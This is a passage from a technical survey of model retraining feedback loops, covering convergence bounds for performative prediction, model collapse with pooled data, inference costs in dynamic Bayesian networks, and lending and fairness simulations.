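The last sum has squares because the nth batch makes up 1/n of the pool, so its random error contributes only 1/n² to the squared error. This sum approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, and is within 1% of that limit after 61 fits. The other two sums grow without bound, so they have no final value for a finite horizon to approximate.

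*Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result for replaced data by proving that the error diverges with probability one, as well as on average. Model collapse is the degradation of models trained on their predecessors' output, but whether the bounded rise of 64% qualifies depends on the exact definition, as *Position* (2025) points out. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) also proves that the error stays bounded in a pool, but suggests that standard retraining may be preferable, partly because a pool requires more and more memory.

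With a steady supply of real text, sampling noise creates a trade-off between training on the latest batch and training on the pool. Suppose half of each batch is real and the random error in a batch is 10% of the initial error. Training on the latest batch soon reaches a typical error of about 11.5% of the initial error and then stops improving. Training on the pool averages out the noise, but the initial error fades slowly, and the typical error falls below 11.5% only after about 100 rounds. The better rule therefore depends on how long the organisation will keep retraining.

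Exact results for such mixtures are scarce. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) claims that no earlier work analysed accumulated data in which developers cannot tell new real samples from generated ones. Hardt's pool is such a case, so the claim can hold only for finite samples. The paper also notes that Barzilai and Shamir's earlier guarantee for accumulated data covers only a limited number of rounds when the sample size is fixed. A modeller cannot use that guarantee for a longer horizon.

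### How much any mix of past rounds can help

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, study what they call affine risk minimizers, which train on a weighted mix of the data from past rounds, with weights that add up to 1. The class includes all three rules in the first table. Every method in it has the same stable points as training on the latest round, because the weights make no difference once all the models in the mix are equal.

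For training on the latest round, the contraction theorem guarantees that the error shrinks by at least a factor of ρ per round. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible under the same assumptions, because in some systems, including the running example, the error shrinks by exactly a factor of ρ.

They also construct a system that limits every affine risk minimizer. Its parameters form a long chain, and each one affects the data for itself and the next. If all parameters start at 0, each round of retraining can move only one more away from 0. Past data contain nothing useful about parameters further along the chain, so no choice of weights can set them correctly.

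At the stable point of this system, each parameter is ρ/(2 − ρ) times the one before it, so after t rounds the remaining error is at least (ρ/(2 − ρ))^t times the initial error. Khorsandi and colleagues state the weaker bound (ρ/2)^t, up to a constant, which makes old data look more useful than it is in their example. At ρ = 0.99, the weaker bound would allow the error to fall to 1% of its initial value after seven rounds, but their system needs at least 231. Training on only the latest round guarantees the same reduction after 459 rounds, so in the worst case old data can only about halve the horizon. At ρ = 0.6, their system needs at least 6 rounds, and training on only the latest round needs at most 10.

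### An improvement that the proof does not establish

Under different assumptions, Khorsandi and colleagues also claim that averaging the last two rounds makes retraining converge in more systems. The loss must be strongly convex in the predictions and have bounded gradients, and they measure sensitivity by comparing the probabilities of each data point under different models. The constants in these assumptions give another contraction factor, κ, and training on the latest round converges if κ is below 1. For the two-round average, they bound each change in the model by 0.866κ times the larger of the previous two changes, so a κ below 1.155 would be enough for convergence.

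The proof contains an error. Over two rounds, the model can move twice as far as in one, so the squared distance can be four times as large, but the proof only allows for it to double. Correcting this changes the factor from 0.866 to 1, which removes the advantage. For averages over more than two rounds, the corrected factor is above 1.

A small example shows that the published bound itself is false. The outcome is 1 or −1 with a mean of 0.9θ, the loss is squared error, and θ stays close to 0, so κ ≈ 0.9. With the two-round average, each change in the model is eventually 0.87 times the change two rounds earlier, but the bound allows at most 0.78.

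In the same paper, Khorsandi and colleagues used real credit data to simulate rejected applicants changing some of their features, and measured how much each model's loss changed when applicants reacted to it. Averaging over two rounds instead of using only one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and longer windows reduced it further by smaller amounts. Time and memory use rose in proportion to the window's length.

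A model that moves slowly provokes smaller reactions, so a smaller change in loss does not necessarily mean faster convergence. For example, after three rounds of the running example, the next update is 0.042 with all past data and 0.086 with the latest round alone, but the model trained on all past data is almost twice as far from the stable point (0.416 compared with 0.216). In the credit simulations, longer windows also reduced the swings in the model's risk, which is better evidence that old data stabilised retraining there.

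### When old data speed up convergence

The direction of the feedback largely determines whether old data help. The table gives the number of rounds until the error in the running example stays below 1% of its initial size, with equal batches and no records from before the first round.

| Feedback coefficient b | Latest round | Last two rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 14 | About 37,000 |
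| −0.3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| −0.6 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| −1.2 | Never | 20 | 5 |

With positive feedback, all the models lie on the same side of the stable point and the older ones are further away, so including them in the average slows convergence. With negative feedback, successive models lie on opposite sides, so averaging partly cancels their errors. If the negative feedback is weak, this cancellation is small and old data still slow convergence. A two-round window improves the long-run speed only when b is below −1/2.

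The tolerance also matters, because when developers train on all rounds, the error falls in proportion to t^(−(1 − b)), which is eventually slower than any geometric decline. At b = −0.6, reducing the error to 0.01% takes about 140 rounds with all the data and 19 with only the latest round. When b is above 1, including old data slows the divergence but does not prevent it. At b = 1.2, the distance to the stable point after 100 rounds is 2.7 times its initial value with all the data and 83 million times with only the latest round.

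Better weights can turn old data into an advantage even with positive feedback. After two rounds of the running example, the mean outcomes are 0.4 and 0.64. Giving the newer outcome a weight of 2.5 and the older one a weight of −1.5 yields

2.5 × 0.64 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 1,

which is exactly the stable point. In general, the right weight for the newer outcome is 1/(1 − b). For b = −0.6 this is 0.625, leaving 0.375 for the older outcome, so an ordinary weighted average is enough. Positive feedback requires a negative weight, which also amplifies noise. The weights 2.5 and −1.5 multiply independent sampling errors by 2.9, whereas 0.625 and 0.375 reduce them by about a quarter.

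Developers can also use past data to choose which model to deploy next, instead of pooling it for training. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give an algorithm for convex losses that uses the data from each deployment to rule out part of the remaining parameter space. The algorithm produces a stable mixture of models, which meets the same condition as a stable sequence. The organisation draws one model from the mixture at random for each prediction.

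For d parameters and a tolerance η, the algorithm needs about d × log(1/η) deployments, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. This holds however strongly people react. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles that number. The corresponding guarantee for retraining on all past data would require more than 100 times as many rounds. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

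Each deployment depends on all earlier ones, because the earlier deployments together determine which parameters remain possible. A first-order graph of this algorithm must therefore include the remaining parameter space in each slice, but it needs far fewer slices than a graph of retraining on a growing pool of data.

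## What inference costs as the horizon and the order grow

Computing time grows in proportion to the horizon but exponentially with the Markov order. Lowering the order therefore saves far more time than shortening the horizon.

### Filtering forward through the slices

To find the probability of some state in round H, a modeller could list every possible history and add up the probabilities of those that end in that state. With S states per slice there are S^H histories, so this works only for very short horizons. Forward filtering gives the same answer by carrying a belief state from slice to slice. A belief state is a probability distribution over the current state, given everything observed so far. Each round takes two steps:

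1. Prediction: multiply the probability of each current state by the probability of moving from it to each next state, and add up the results for each next state.
2. Correction: multiply each next state's probability by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescale so that the total is 1.

Suppose the video platform's audience is either engaged or bored, and stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.8. If the probability of an engaged audience is now 0.7, the predicted probability for the next round is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The platform then records high watch time, which has a probability of 0.9 with an engaged audience and 0.3 with a bored one. The corrected probability of an engaged audience is 0.558/(0.558 + 0.114) = 0.83. Forecasts of future rounds don't include this correction because there are no observations yet.

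In a first-order process, the belief state contains all the information about the past that matters for the future. Murphy (2002) explains in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* that the computer therefore needs to keep only two slices in memory at a time. It adds slice 2, sums out slice 1, adds slice 3, and so on.

### The cost of each extra lag

*The Computational Power of Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Brulé, 2016) describes how to collapse all the discrete variables of a slice into a single variable with one state for every combination of values. Six binary variables give S = 2⁶ = 64 states. At order k, the next state depends on the last k slices, which have S^k combinations of states. The transition table needs a probability for each of the S next states given each combination, so it has S^(k + 1) entries. A forward pass uses every entry once per round, so a horizon of H rounds takes about H ×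 S^(k + 1) operations.

| Order k | Entries in the table | Operations for 10 rounds | Operations for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 40,960 | 81,920 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 2.6 million | 5.2 million |
| 3 | 16.8 million | 168 million | 336 million |

Doubling the horizon doubles the work, while each extra lag multiplies it by 64. State augmentation does not avoid this growth, because the larger slice has S^k states. It can even increase the computation if the modeller stores the result as an ordinary square matrix. At order 2, that matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries, but only 262,144 of them are nonzero.

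The table must also be estimated from data. An organisation that has deployed 40 models has observed only 39 transitions, far too few to estimate even the 4,096 probabilities at order 1 without further assumptions.

### Why the interface determines the cost

Collapsing a slice into one variable ignores the graph's missing arrows. Murphy proves that the belief state needs to cover only the variables with arrows into the next slice, called the outgoing interface. Once these are known, the rest of the slice adds no information about later rounds.

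In the retraining template, only the population state S(t) and the training data R(t) have such arrows. Suppose for counting purposes that all variables are binary, that developers train only on the latest round, and that θ(t) has no direct arrow into R(t). The modeller starts with a joint table for S(t − 1) and R(t − 1), adds each variable once its parents are in the table, and sums a variable out once all its children are in:

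1. Add θ(t) and sum out R(t − 1).
2. Add S(t) and sum out S(t − 1).
3. Add X(t) and Y(t), and sum out θ(t).
4. Add R(t), and sum out X(t) and Y(t).

The result is a table for S(t) and R(t), which is used in the next round. Each table along the way covers at most four variables, so it has at most 16 entries. If R(t) also depends directly on θ(t) and R(t − 1), the largest table covers six variables and has 64 entries. Every round has the same tables, so the horizon only determines how many times the computer repeats the steps.

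A graph with few arrows can still have a wide interface, meaning that many variables connect one slice to the next. Friedman, Murphy and Russell, in *Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks*, warn that the size of the belief state is generally exponential in the number of these variables, even in a sparse network. The variables may start out independent, but they soon share ancestors in earlier rounds. In an example from Boyen and Koller's *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (2013, first presented in 1998), all the variables of a sparse network are correlated by the third slice, or by the second if there are observations. The modeller then cannot split the belief state into separate small tables without losing accuracy.

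Inference takes the same amount of computation each round only if the slice stays the same. If developers keep every old batch and the graph stores each one in a separate variable instead of pooling them, the interface widens every round, and doubling the horizon much more than doubles the total computation.

### Lags that do not need the full table

Usually only a few variables have long lags. Suppose only one of the six binary variables has an effect two rounds later. The belief then has to cover the current slice and one variable from the previous slice, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations instead of 4,096. A round takes at most 128 × 64 = 8,192 operations, compared with 262,144 for the full table at order 2.

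Murphy describes another saving, the mixed-memory model, which replaces the joint effect of several lags by a weighted average of separate effects:

P(next state | last k states) = w₁P₁(next | 1 round ago) + … + w_k P_k(next | k rounds ago).

At order 3, this model needs three tables of 4,096 entries and three weights instead of 16.8 million entries. With fixed weights, a forecast needs only the separate distributions of the last three slices, so a round takes about 12,000 operations. Correcting for observations still requires the joint distribution of those slices. The model assumes that lags do not interact, so it cannot represent borrowers who change their behaviour only after two strict lending models in a row.

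A countdown variable, which Murphy uses for states of variable length, can handle a long wait before a single reaction. When the population enters a new state, the model draws a number of rounds, counts down to zero and only then allows another change. With 64 states and waits of up to 12 rounds, a round takes about 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 operations, provided the program takes advantage of the countdown being deterministic. A full table of order 12 would have about 3 × 10²³ entries. The countdown model assumes that nothing else about the waiting period affects what happens next.

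The exponential growth disappears if all equations are linear and the noise is normally distributed. The belief is then a normal distribution, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe exactly. Six continuous variables at order 3 need an 18 × 18 covariance matrix, with 324 entries. In *Multivariate time-series modelling and forecasting with high-order dynamic Bayesian networks*, Quesada López (2023) used networks of this type to forecast temperatures in an industrial furnace thousands of hours ahead. Raising the order reduced the forecast error up to a point, after which the networks began to overfit, so the order still needs a limit even when inference takes little computation.

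### Shortcuts for long horizons

**Repeated squaring.** If the transition matrix T is the same in every round, calculating T², T⁴, T⁸ and so on reaches round 1,024 in ten matrix multiplications. Each takes S³ operations, or 262,144 for S = 64, so the total is 2.6 million, compared with 4.2 million for a forward pass. For 100 rounds, squaring takes almost four times as many operations as the forward pass. Squaring is most useful for comparing many starting distributions, because the same power of T applies to all of them. The number of operations grows rapidly with the order, and one multiplication at order 2 takes 69 billion. The method also fails when the transitions change between rounds, as they do with a growing pool of training data, and it cannot incorporate observations from intermediate rounds.

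**Storing only some slices.** A forecast needs only the latest belief, and Brandherm and Jameson give an exact procedure that rolls up old slices and evaluates the network in constant space. Estimating an earlier round from later data is harder because it requires a backward pass that uses the beliefs from the forward pass. For 100 rounds, the computer can store every tenth belief and recompute the others one block at a time. This keeps the answer exact and holds about 20 beliefs in memory instead of 100, but it roughly doubles the forward work.

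Boyen and Koller also suggest estimating each round from a small window of rounds on either side. They present this as a hope for later work, since their proof covers only reasoning forward in time.

**Monte Carlo simulation** estimates a probability by simulating many random histories and counting how many end in the state of interest, instead of tracking every state. Simulating six variables for 20 rounds in 10,000 histories takes 1.2 million random draws at any order, whereas the exact calculation at order 3 takes 336 million operations. However, the estimate has sampling error. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is half a percentage point, and halving it takes four times as many histories. If the true probability is 0.001, only about ten of the 10,000 histories end in that state, and the estimate is typically off by about a third.

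Simulation works less well when the modeller has observations to match. Particle filtering weights each simulated history by how well it fits the data, but one history often ends up with nearly all the weight. Murphy measures this with the effective number of samples, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four histories with weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 count as only 1.06 samples. Copying the heavy histories and dropping the light ones restores equal weights but reduces variety. This loss of variety is severe in nearly deterministic systems, where the copies stay almost identical. Retraining on large datasets is nearly deterministic because the data largely determine the next model.

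The modeller can end the forward pass early once the belief has stopped changing. But, as with small model updates, a small change in one round does not show that the belief has settled. Suppose a population stays in its current state with probability 0.9999 and otherwise switches to the only other one. The probability of the starting state falls from 1 to 0.9999 in the first round, and eventually to 0.5. A rule that stops when the change is below 0.001 would stop after the first round, with an answer almost twice the correct one. Early stopping also fails for a population that alternates between two distributions, because the belief never stops changing.

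### Approximating the belief in every round

When the interface has too many variables to track an exact belief, Boyen and Koller divide them into groups and treat the groups as independent. In each round, their algorithm carries the approximate belief forward exactly, updates it with the new observation, and then replaces the result with the product of the groups' marginal distributions. For ten binary variables, using two groups of five replaces a joint table of 1,024 entries with two tables of 32 entries each.

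Each replacement adds an error, and the concern is that these errors accumulate over a long horizon. Boyen and Koller measure the error by the relative entropy between the true belief p and the approximate belief q,

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

They use relative entropy rather than straight-line distance because it does not increase on average when both beliefs are updated on the same observation. Conditioning on an observation can enlarge straight-line distance without limit.

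Random transitions shrink the error. Each current state gives a distribution over the next state, and the overlap between two such distributions is the probability they share. The mixing rate γ is the smallest overlap for any pair of current states. In the audience example, the next-state distributions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so γ = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Boyen and Koller prove that each transition multiplies the relative entropy by at most 1 − γ. Their proof splits the transition into two stages. In the first, the process loses all information about which belief the state came from with probability γ, so only a fraction 1 − γ of the relative entropy remains. The second stage cannot increase it.

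If each approximation adds at most ε to the error, the total after any number of rounds is at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … ≤ ε/γ.

With γ = 0.4, the bound is 2.5ε for any number of rounds. It holds on average over possible observations, so the error may be much larger after a very unlikely sequence of them, although later transitions shrink it again.

Combining many variables can make the mixing rate very small. Suppose six independent binary variables each flip with probability 0.1 per round. Each has a mixing rate of 0.2, but for all six together it is about 0.017, because a slice of six zeros and a slice of six ones rarely lead to the same next slice. Boyen and Koller show that the rate of 0.2 still holds if the approximate belief treats the variables as independent, even when the true belief does not. If the groups affect each other, the guaranteed rate falls to

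(γ/r)^q,

where γ is now the lowest rate of any group, r is the largest number of groups that affect one group, and q is the largest number that one group affects, counting the group itself in both. With γ = 0.2 and r = q = 2, the rate is 0.01 and the bound is 100ε. The exponent q penalises variables with many effects, and the deployed model in a retraining loop is usually one of them.

### What the experiments found

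Boyen and Koller tested the method on two existing networks by comparing it with exact inference. One network monitors freeway traffic and has ten variables in its belief state. Splitting these into two groups of five reduced the time per slice from 1.72 to 0.11 seconds. The error averaged 0.0007 over 1,000 rounds and did not grow, though it occasionally peaked at up to 0.065. An error of 0.0007 means that no event's probability is off by more than about two percentage points. The other network monitors a water purification plant. On that network, the method was 31 times as fast as exact inference, and the error averaged 0.006 over 3,000 rounds.

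They also compared three ways of grouping the traffic variables:

| Group sizes | Guaranteed mixing rate | Average error | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 | 15 times |
| 3, 2, 4 and 1 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 | 20 times |
| 3, 3 and 4, ignoring the arrows | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 20 times |

Groups that followed the graph's structure were far more accurate, as the theory suggests. But the numerical bound was useless here, because at a mixing rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸, guaranteeing an error of 0.0007 would require each approximation to add an error of less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so the evidence that the method works on such networks comes from the experiments.

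Observations usually lowered the average error, and without them the error settled at a constant level. A forecast of future retraining has no observations to lower its error. Even the single exact step in each round can take too much computation. *The Factored Frontier Algorithm for Approximate Inference in DBNs* (Murphy and Weiss, 2001) avoids this step by keeping the belief in separate factors throughout.

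### When retraining mixes too slowly

Retraining can converge quickly and still have a mixing rate close to zero. In the running example, models 0 and 1 lead to 0.4 and 1 in the next round. If training has no random error, the two paths get closer but never reach exactly the same model, so their overlap is zero and ε/γ is infinite.

Random error in training creates some overlap. If its standard deviation is 0.04, the two next models have normal distributions centred 15 standard deviations apart, which overlap by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. More training data would reduce the random error and make the bound even worse, although retraining would converge just as fast.

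Over five rounds the overlap rises to 0.44 because the gap between the paths shrinks while the random errors add up. A modeller who approximates the belief only in every fifth round of a forecast can therefore use the bound, but must compute five exact steps in a row.

Three other features of retraining can make the mixing rate zero or push it towards zero:

- With state augmentation, a slice contains an exact copy of an earlier value. Two states with different current models then cannot lead to the same next slice, so γ = 0 for a single round whenever the order is above 1.
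- Populations that differ in a permanent attribute, such as group membership, never overlap, however many rounds pass.
- A growing pool of training data loses information about its past ever more slowly.

Murphy writes that Boyen and Koller's method does worst when transitions are deterministic and there are no informative observations, because the error can then grow over time. Simulation is a better choice for such a forecast, since a nearly deterministic process needs few simulated histories.

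### Choosing a sequence of retraining decisions

The operation counts so far assume that developers follow a fixed rule. If they can instead choose in each round to retrain on the latest data, retrain on all data or keep the current model, there are 3^H possible plans over H rounds. Doubling the horizon squares the number of plans, from 59,049 for ten rounds to about 3.5 billion for 20. Evaluating one plan over 20 rounds takes 81,920 operations at S = 64 and order 1, so evaluating all of them takes about 3 × 10¹⁴.

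If developers can observe the full state before each decision and the total harm is a sum over rounds, they can avoid listing the plans. They first find the best decision for every state in the last round, use those results to find the best decisions in the round before, and continue backwards. This takes about 20 × 3 × 4,096 = 245,760 operations, only three times as many as one forecast. The method requires a first-order slice, because the best decision in a state must not depend on how the system got there.

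A hidden population state removes this advantage, because the best decision then depends on all the observations so far. With two possible observations after each decision, a plan for four rounds must specify 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decisions, and there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, such plans. For five rounds there are about 6 × 10¹⁴.

Boyen and Koller's approximation can reduce the computation needed to evaluate each plan. Their proof treats one round at a time, so the transition may depend on the decision, as long as it stays random enough under every decision. But the number of plans stays the same, and they consider it more speculative to use approximate beliefs to construct the plans. A modeller can instead compare a few schedules, such as retraining every round, every fifth round or every tenth. Each schedule is a fixed rule, so evaluating it takes only one forward pass.

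## What simulations of retraining loops found

Researchers also study retraining by simulating it. They specify how people respond to a model and run the loop for a chosen number of rounds. The horizon and the Markov order are settings of the simulation, and changing either one can reverse the conclusion.

### Applicants who game a credit score

Perdomo and colleagues tested their convergence theorem on a simulated bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. They used data on 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features per person. Applicants can change three of these features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold. They want a low predicted risk, but the cost of a change grows with its square. Their best response is

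new features = original features − εθ,

where θ contains the model's weights on the three features. A higher ε makes changes cheaper. The applicants only look safer, because the changes do not affect whether they default.

Applicants always start from their original features, so earlier models don't affect their response and the Markov order is one by construction. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, the models oscillated at high ε.

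The theorem's condition was far too strict to use for choosing a horizon for this system. With the regularization that Perdomo and colleagues used, γ is about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Only one of the values they tried, 0.01, met this condition. With a single gradient step per round, no value of ε met the corresponding condition, but the models still converged when ε was small.

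### Applicants who react late

Brown and colleagues added memory to this simulation. They made three copies of the 18,357 people, which reacted with lags of zero, one and two rounds respectively. They ran the loop for 300 rounds at response strengths (ε) of 1, 25 and 75.

At strengths 1 and 25, accuracy levelled off well before the models stopped changing. Stable accuracy is therefore poor evidence that retraining has converged. A modeller interested only in accuracy could still use a much shorter horizon than one who wants to know the final model.

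Brown and colleagues compared retraining every round with waiting until every third round. At strengths 1 and 25, waiting reduced the number of retrainings needed for convergence, but retraining every round converged in fewer elapsed rounds at every strength. At strength 75, accuracy also rose much more slowly with waiting.

The groups' rates of favourable predictions differed at the start but converged after about ten rounds. At strength 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. Brown and colleagues had expected waiting to treat the groups more equally, but they concluded that neither method had a clear advantage. If the rates were exactly equal after the first ten rounds, the gap over all 300 rounds would be only about 0.08%, so a long horizon can make an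 early disadvantage look negligible.

The response formula explains why the gap disappears. When applicants react to the current model, their predicted log-odds of default fall by ε times the sum of the model's squared weights on the three features. If ε = 25 and the only nonzero weight of the three is 0.2, the log-odds fall by 25 × 0.2² = 1, which lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. Applicants in the slower groups have not reacted yet, so their predicted risk stays at 50%.

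Now suppose retraining halves the weight from 0.2 to 0.1. The first group's reduction is 25 × 0.1² = 0.25. The second group is still reacting to the old weight, so its reduction is 25 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the slower group benefits more in that round. Once the weights stop changing, all groups get the same reduction.

The three groups started with identical people, so their response lags caused the whole gap. A simulation in which everyone reacts at once would show no gap, however long it ran. Brown and colleagues also repeated the experiment ten times with randomly drawn starting groups. The findings held, except that retraining every round converged more slowly from some starting groups at strength 75.

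### One round against many

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined whether fairness rules help disadvantaged groups. In their one-round lending model, credit scores rise after repayment and fall after default, while rejected applicants keep the same score on average. The change in a group's mean score is the sum, over all scores, of

share of the group with that score × share of them who get a loan × expected change in their score.

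Suppose repayment adds 50 points to an applicant's score and default subtracts 100. A loan raises the expected score if the probability of repayment is above 67%. If the bank loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repayment, it makes a profit only above 80%. A bank that maximises profit therefore rejects some people whom a loan would help. Requiring equal approval rates for both groups may lead the bank to accept them, but may also lead it to accept people below 67%, whom loans harm on average.

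Liu and colleagues studied this rule and a second one, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. They proved that either rule can raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's mean score. Under a mild assumption, maximising profit never lowers the mean score. Their experiments with credit scores from 2003 were consistent with the theory.

They stopped after one round for two reasons. The designer of a system usually knows when someone will evaluate it and perhaps redesign it, and over longer periods changes in the wider economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. They pointed out that the formalism still allows the model to be repeated over several rounds.

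A second round of lending can turn a loss in a group's mean score into a gain. Suppose everyone in the group has a 60% chance of repaying a loan, and that repaying raises a person's score by 50 points while defaulting lowers it by 100. The first loan changes the mean score by 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so lending looks harmful after one round. Now suppose the bank makes a second loan only to those who repaid, and they have a 90% chance of repaying again. They gain 35 points each on average, which adds 21 points to the group's mean and leaves it 11 points higher than at the start.

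The result changes again if the bank has to keep lending to the whole group. Suppose those who defaulted have a 30% chance of repaying the second loan. They lose 55 points each on average, which lowers the group's mean by 22 points, to 11 below its starting value. The two-round result therefore depends on whom the bank accepts in the second round, which a one-round model does not specify.

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues later ran the lending loop for longer in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), a set of simulation studies. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) cites work from 2020 as showing that single-step analyses fail to predict long-term behaviour, even with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants.

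*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) simulates 200 rounds of lending under policies that aim for long-term fairness. In the first 20 rounds, the two groups had very different probabilities of getting a loan and of repaying it. These probabilities later settled close together, and the bank's utility converged within 50 rounds. An evaluation after 20 rounds would therefore show a large disparity that almost disappears by round 200.

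Some systems never settle on a final outcome. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) analyses two groups with equal advantages and finds that they reach parity on average in the long term, but chance repeatedly opens short-term gaps between them that later close. The result at any single end date therefore depends partly on luck, so measuring how often large gaps occur is more informative. If one group has even a very small affinity advantage, which works through network effects, the gap can become permanent.

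*Simulating Eutopia* also reports that, under objectives based on equal opportunity, between a fifth and a quarter of each group never received a loan, and the disadvantaged group's access to loans declined throughout deployment. A single round cannot show either effect, and the same approval rate can exclude very different numbers of people over time. For example, if the bank approved a random 30% of applicants in every round, 24% would have no loan after four rounds and only 3% after ten, whereas 70% would never get one if it approved the same 30% every time. In the paper's comparison, only one objective, which measures fairness by outcomes instead of decisions, kept access equitable between groups, within groups and over time.

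### When predictions replace the data

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, simulated a regression model whose predictions enter its own training data. They started with 2,000 artificial records and compared two ways of updating them:

- **Sliding window:** The training set contains 600 records. Each step removes the oldest record and adds one of the remaining 1,400, so the simulation ends after at most 1,400 steps.
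- **Sampled updates:** The training set contains all 2,000 records. Each step picks a record and may replace its outcome, so the simulation can run indefinitely.

In both cases, a parameter called usage sets the probability that the new outcome comes from a user who saw the model's prediction. Such a user's outcome equals the prediction plus random noise. A second parameter, s, scales the variance of the noise, so users follow predictions more closely when s is low.

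Usage and s determined how the prediction errors changed. When every outcome followed the prediction exactly (usage 1, s = 0), the measured errors shrank towards zero. With usage 1 and s = 3, the errors kept spreading. With usage 0.1 and s = 0.9, their distribution hardly changed. In the first case, the errors shrank because the model's predictions had replaced the outcomes used to test it, not because the model had learned more about the original outcomes.

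Veprikov and colleagues also tested whether a short run is enough to predict a long one. They proved that, for a class of systems in which the same transition applies at every step, the logarithm of the density of errors at zero follows a straight line over time. For these systems, a modeller could fit the line to a short run and extend it. The sliding-window results did not fit such a line, and they changed noticeably around step 600, when the window has lost all its original records and the share of reused predictions stops rising. With usage 0.1, this share is 5% after 300 steps and 10% from step 600 on. A modeller who stopped after 300 steps would be extrapolating from a period when the mix of training data was still changing.

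Sampled updates fitted the line well with usage 1 and s = 3. In another setting, most runs showed two straight segments with different slopes. Veprikov and colleagues suggest that the slope changes once predictions have replaced all the original outcomes. If every step replaces one outcome at random, replacing 99% of them takes about 9,200 steps. A much shorter run might show only the first slope.

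The developers retrain only after a fixed number of these steps, so a step is not the same as a deployment round. The change at step 600 comes after 30 rounds if they retrain every 20 steps, but after six if they retrain every 100. Both setups discard old outcomes, so neither shows what happens when developers keep all their data. The experiments used only two artificial datasets and three ways of fitting a linear regression.

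### When only accepted applicants have outcomes

The convergence theorem assumes that developers observe the outcome for everyone. But a bank only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on accepted applicants alone can lead to the wrong model even if people do not react to the model.

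Their example has two types of applicant, and everyone would repay a loan. 90% of applicants are type −1 and 10% are type 1. The model has one parameter, θ, which must lie between 0 and some maximum B. An applicant's score is θ times their type, and the bank accepts anyone who scores at least 0. Raising θ raises the predicted probability of repayment for type 1 and lowers it for type −1. If the model is trained on outcomes for all applicants, the best allowed value is θ = 0, because type −1 is much more common.

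If the bank starts with θ above 0, it accepts only type 1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to B, where it stays. If the bank starts with θ at exactly 0, it accepts everyone and θ remains 0. Retraining on accepted applicants therefore has two stable points, and the starting model determines which one it reaches. With outcomes for all applicants, the only stable point is 0.

A longer horizon does not help the bank here. The bank reaches the wrong stable point after one round and can never detect the mistake from its records, because every accepted applicant repays. Adding old records does not help either, since they also contain only type 1 applicants.

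Valdrighi and colleagues propose robust retraining, which uses rejected applicants' features even though their outcomes are unknown. It places lower and upper bounds on each rejected applicant's probability of repayment, based on similar accepted applicants, and minimises an upper bound on the loss possible within those bounds. For example, if the probability changes by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between applicants and an accepted applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, a rejected applicant one unit away has a chance of between 35% and 65%.

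Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that robust retraining converges. They prove that it stays within a limited distance of the full-outcome stable point. Let κ be the largest possible difference between one robust update and the corresponding update with full outcomes. If retraining with full outcomes has contraction factor ρ, then

distance after t rounds ≤ ρ^t × D + κ(1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ),

where D is the starting distance. With ρ = 0.6 and κ = 0.1, the first term falls below 1% of D after ten rounds, but the second approaches 0.25. A longer horizon removes only the first term. Reducing the second requires better information about rejected applicants.

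A simulation of lending tested robust retraining over 400 rounds, with 100,000 applicants per round. An applicant's credit score rose if their probability of repayment was above 50% and fell if it was below, and the change was larger when the model predicted a higher probability. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds fell quickly to about 0.1 and then slowly to 0.08. After 400 rounds, robust retraining was 0.212 from the stable point that retraining with full outcomes reached. Retraining only on accepted applicants ended further away. Averaging over the last three rounds of accepted applicants gave almost the same result as using only the latest round.

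The bounds depend on knowing how quickly the probability of repayment changes between similar applicants. Under a fixed cutoff, the bank cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone, however many rounds it observes. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore also estimated the rate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants. They got 0.287 instead of the correct 0.15. Using this estimate raised the final distance from 0.212 to 0.363, which was still smaller than for any competing method.

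The loss was much less sensitive to these errors. When Valdrighi and colleagues changed the assumed rate by up to 50% in either direction, the final distance ranged from 0.159 to 0.282, but the loss stayed at 0.336. As in the simulation by Brown and colleagues, a modeller who watches only predictive performance may miss large differences between models.

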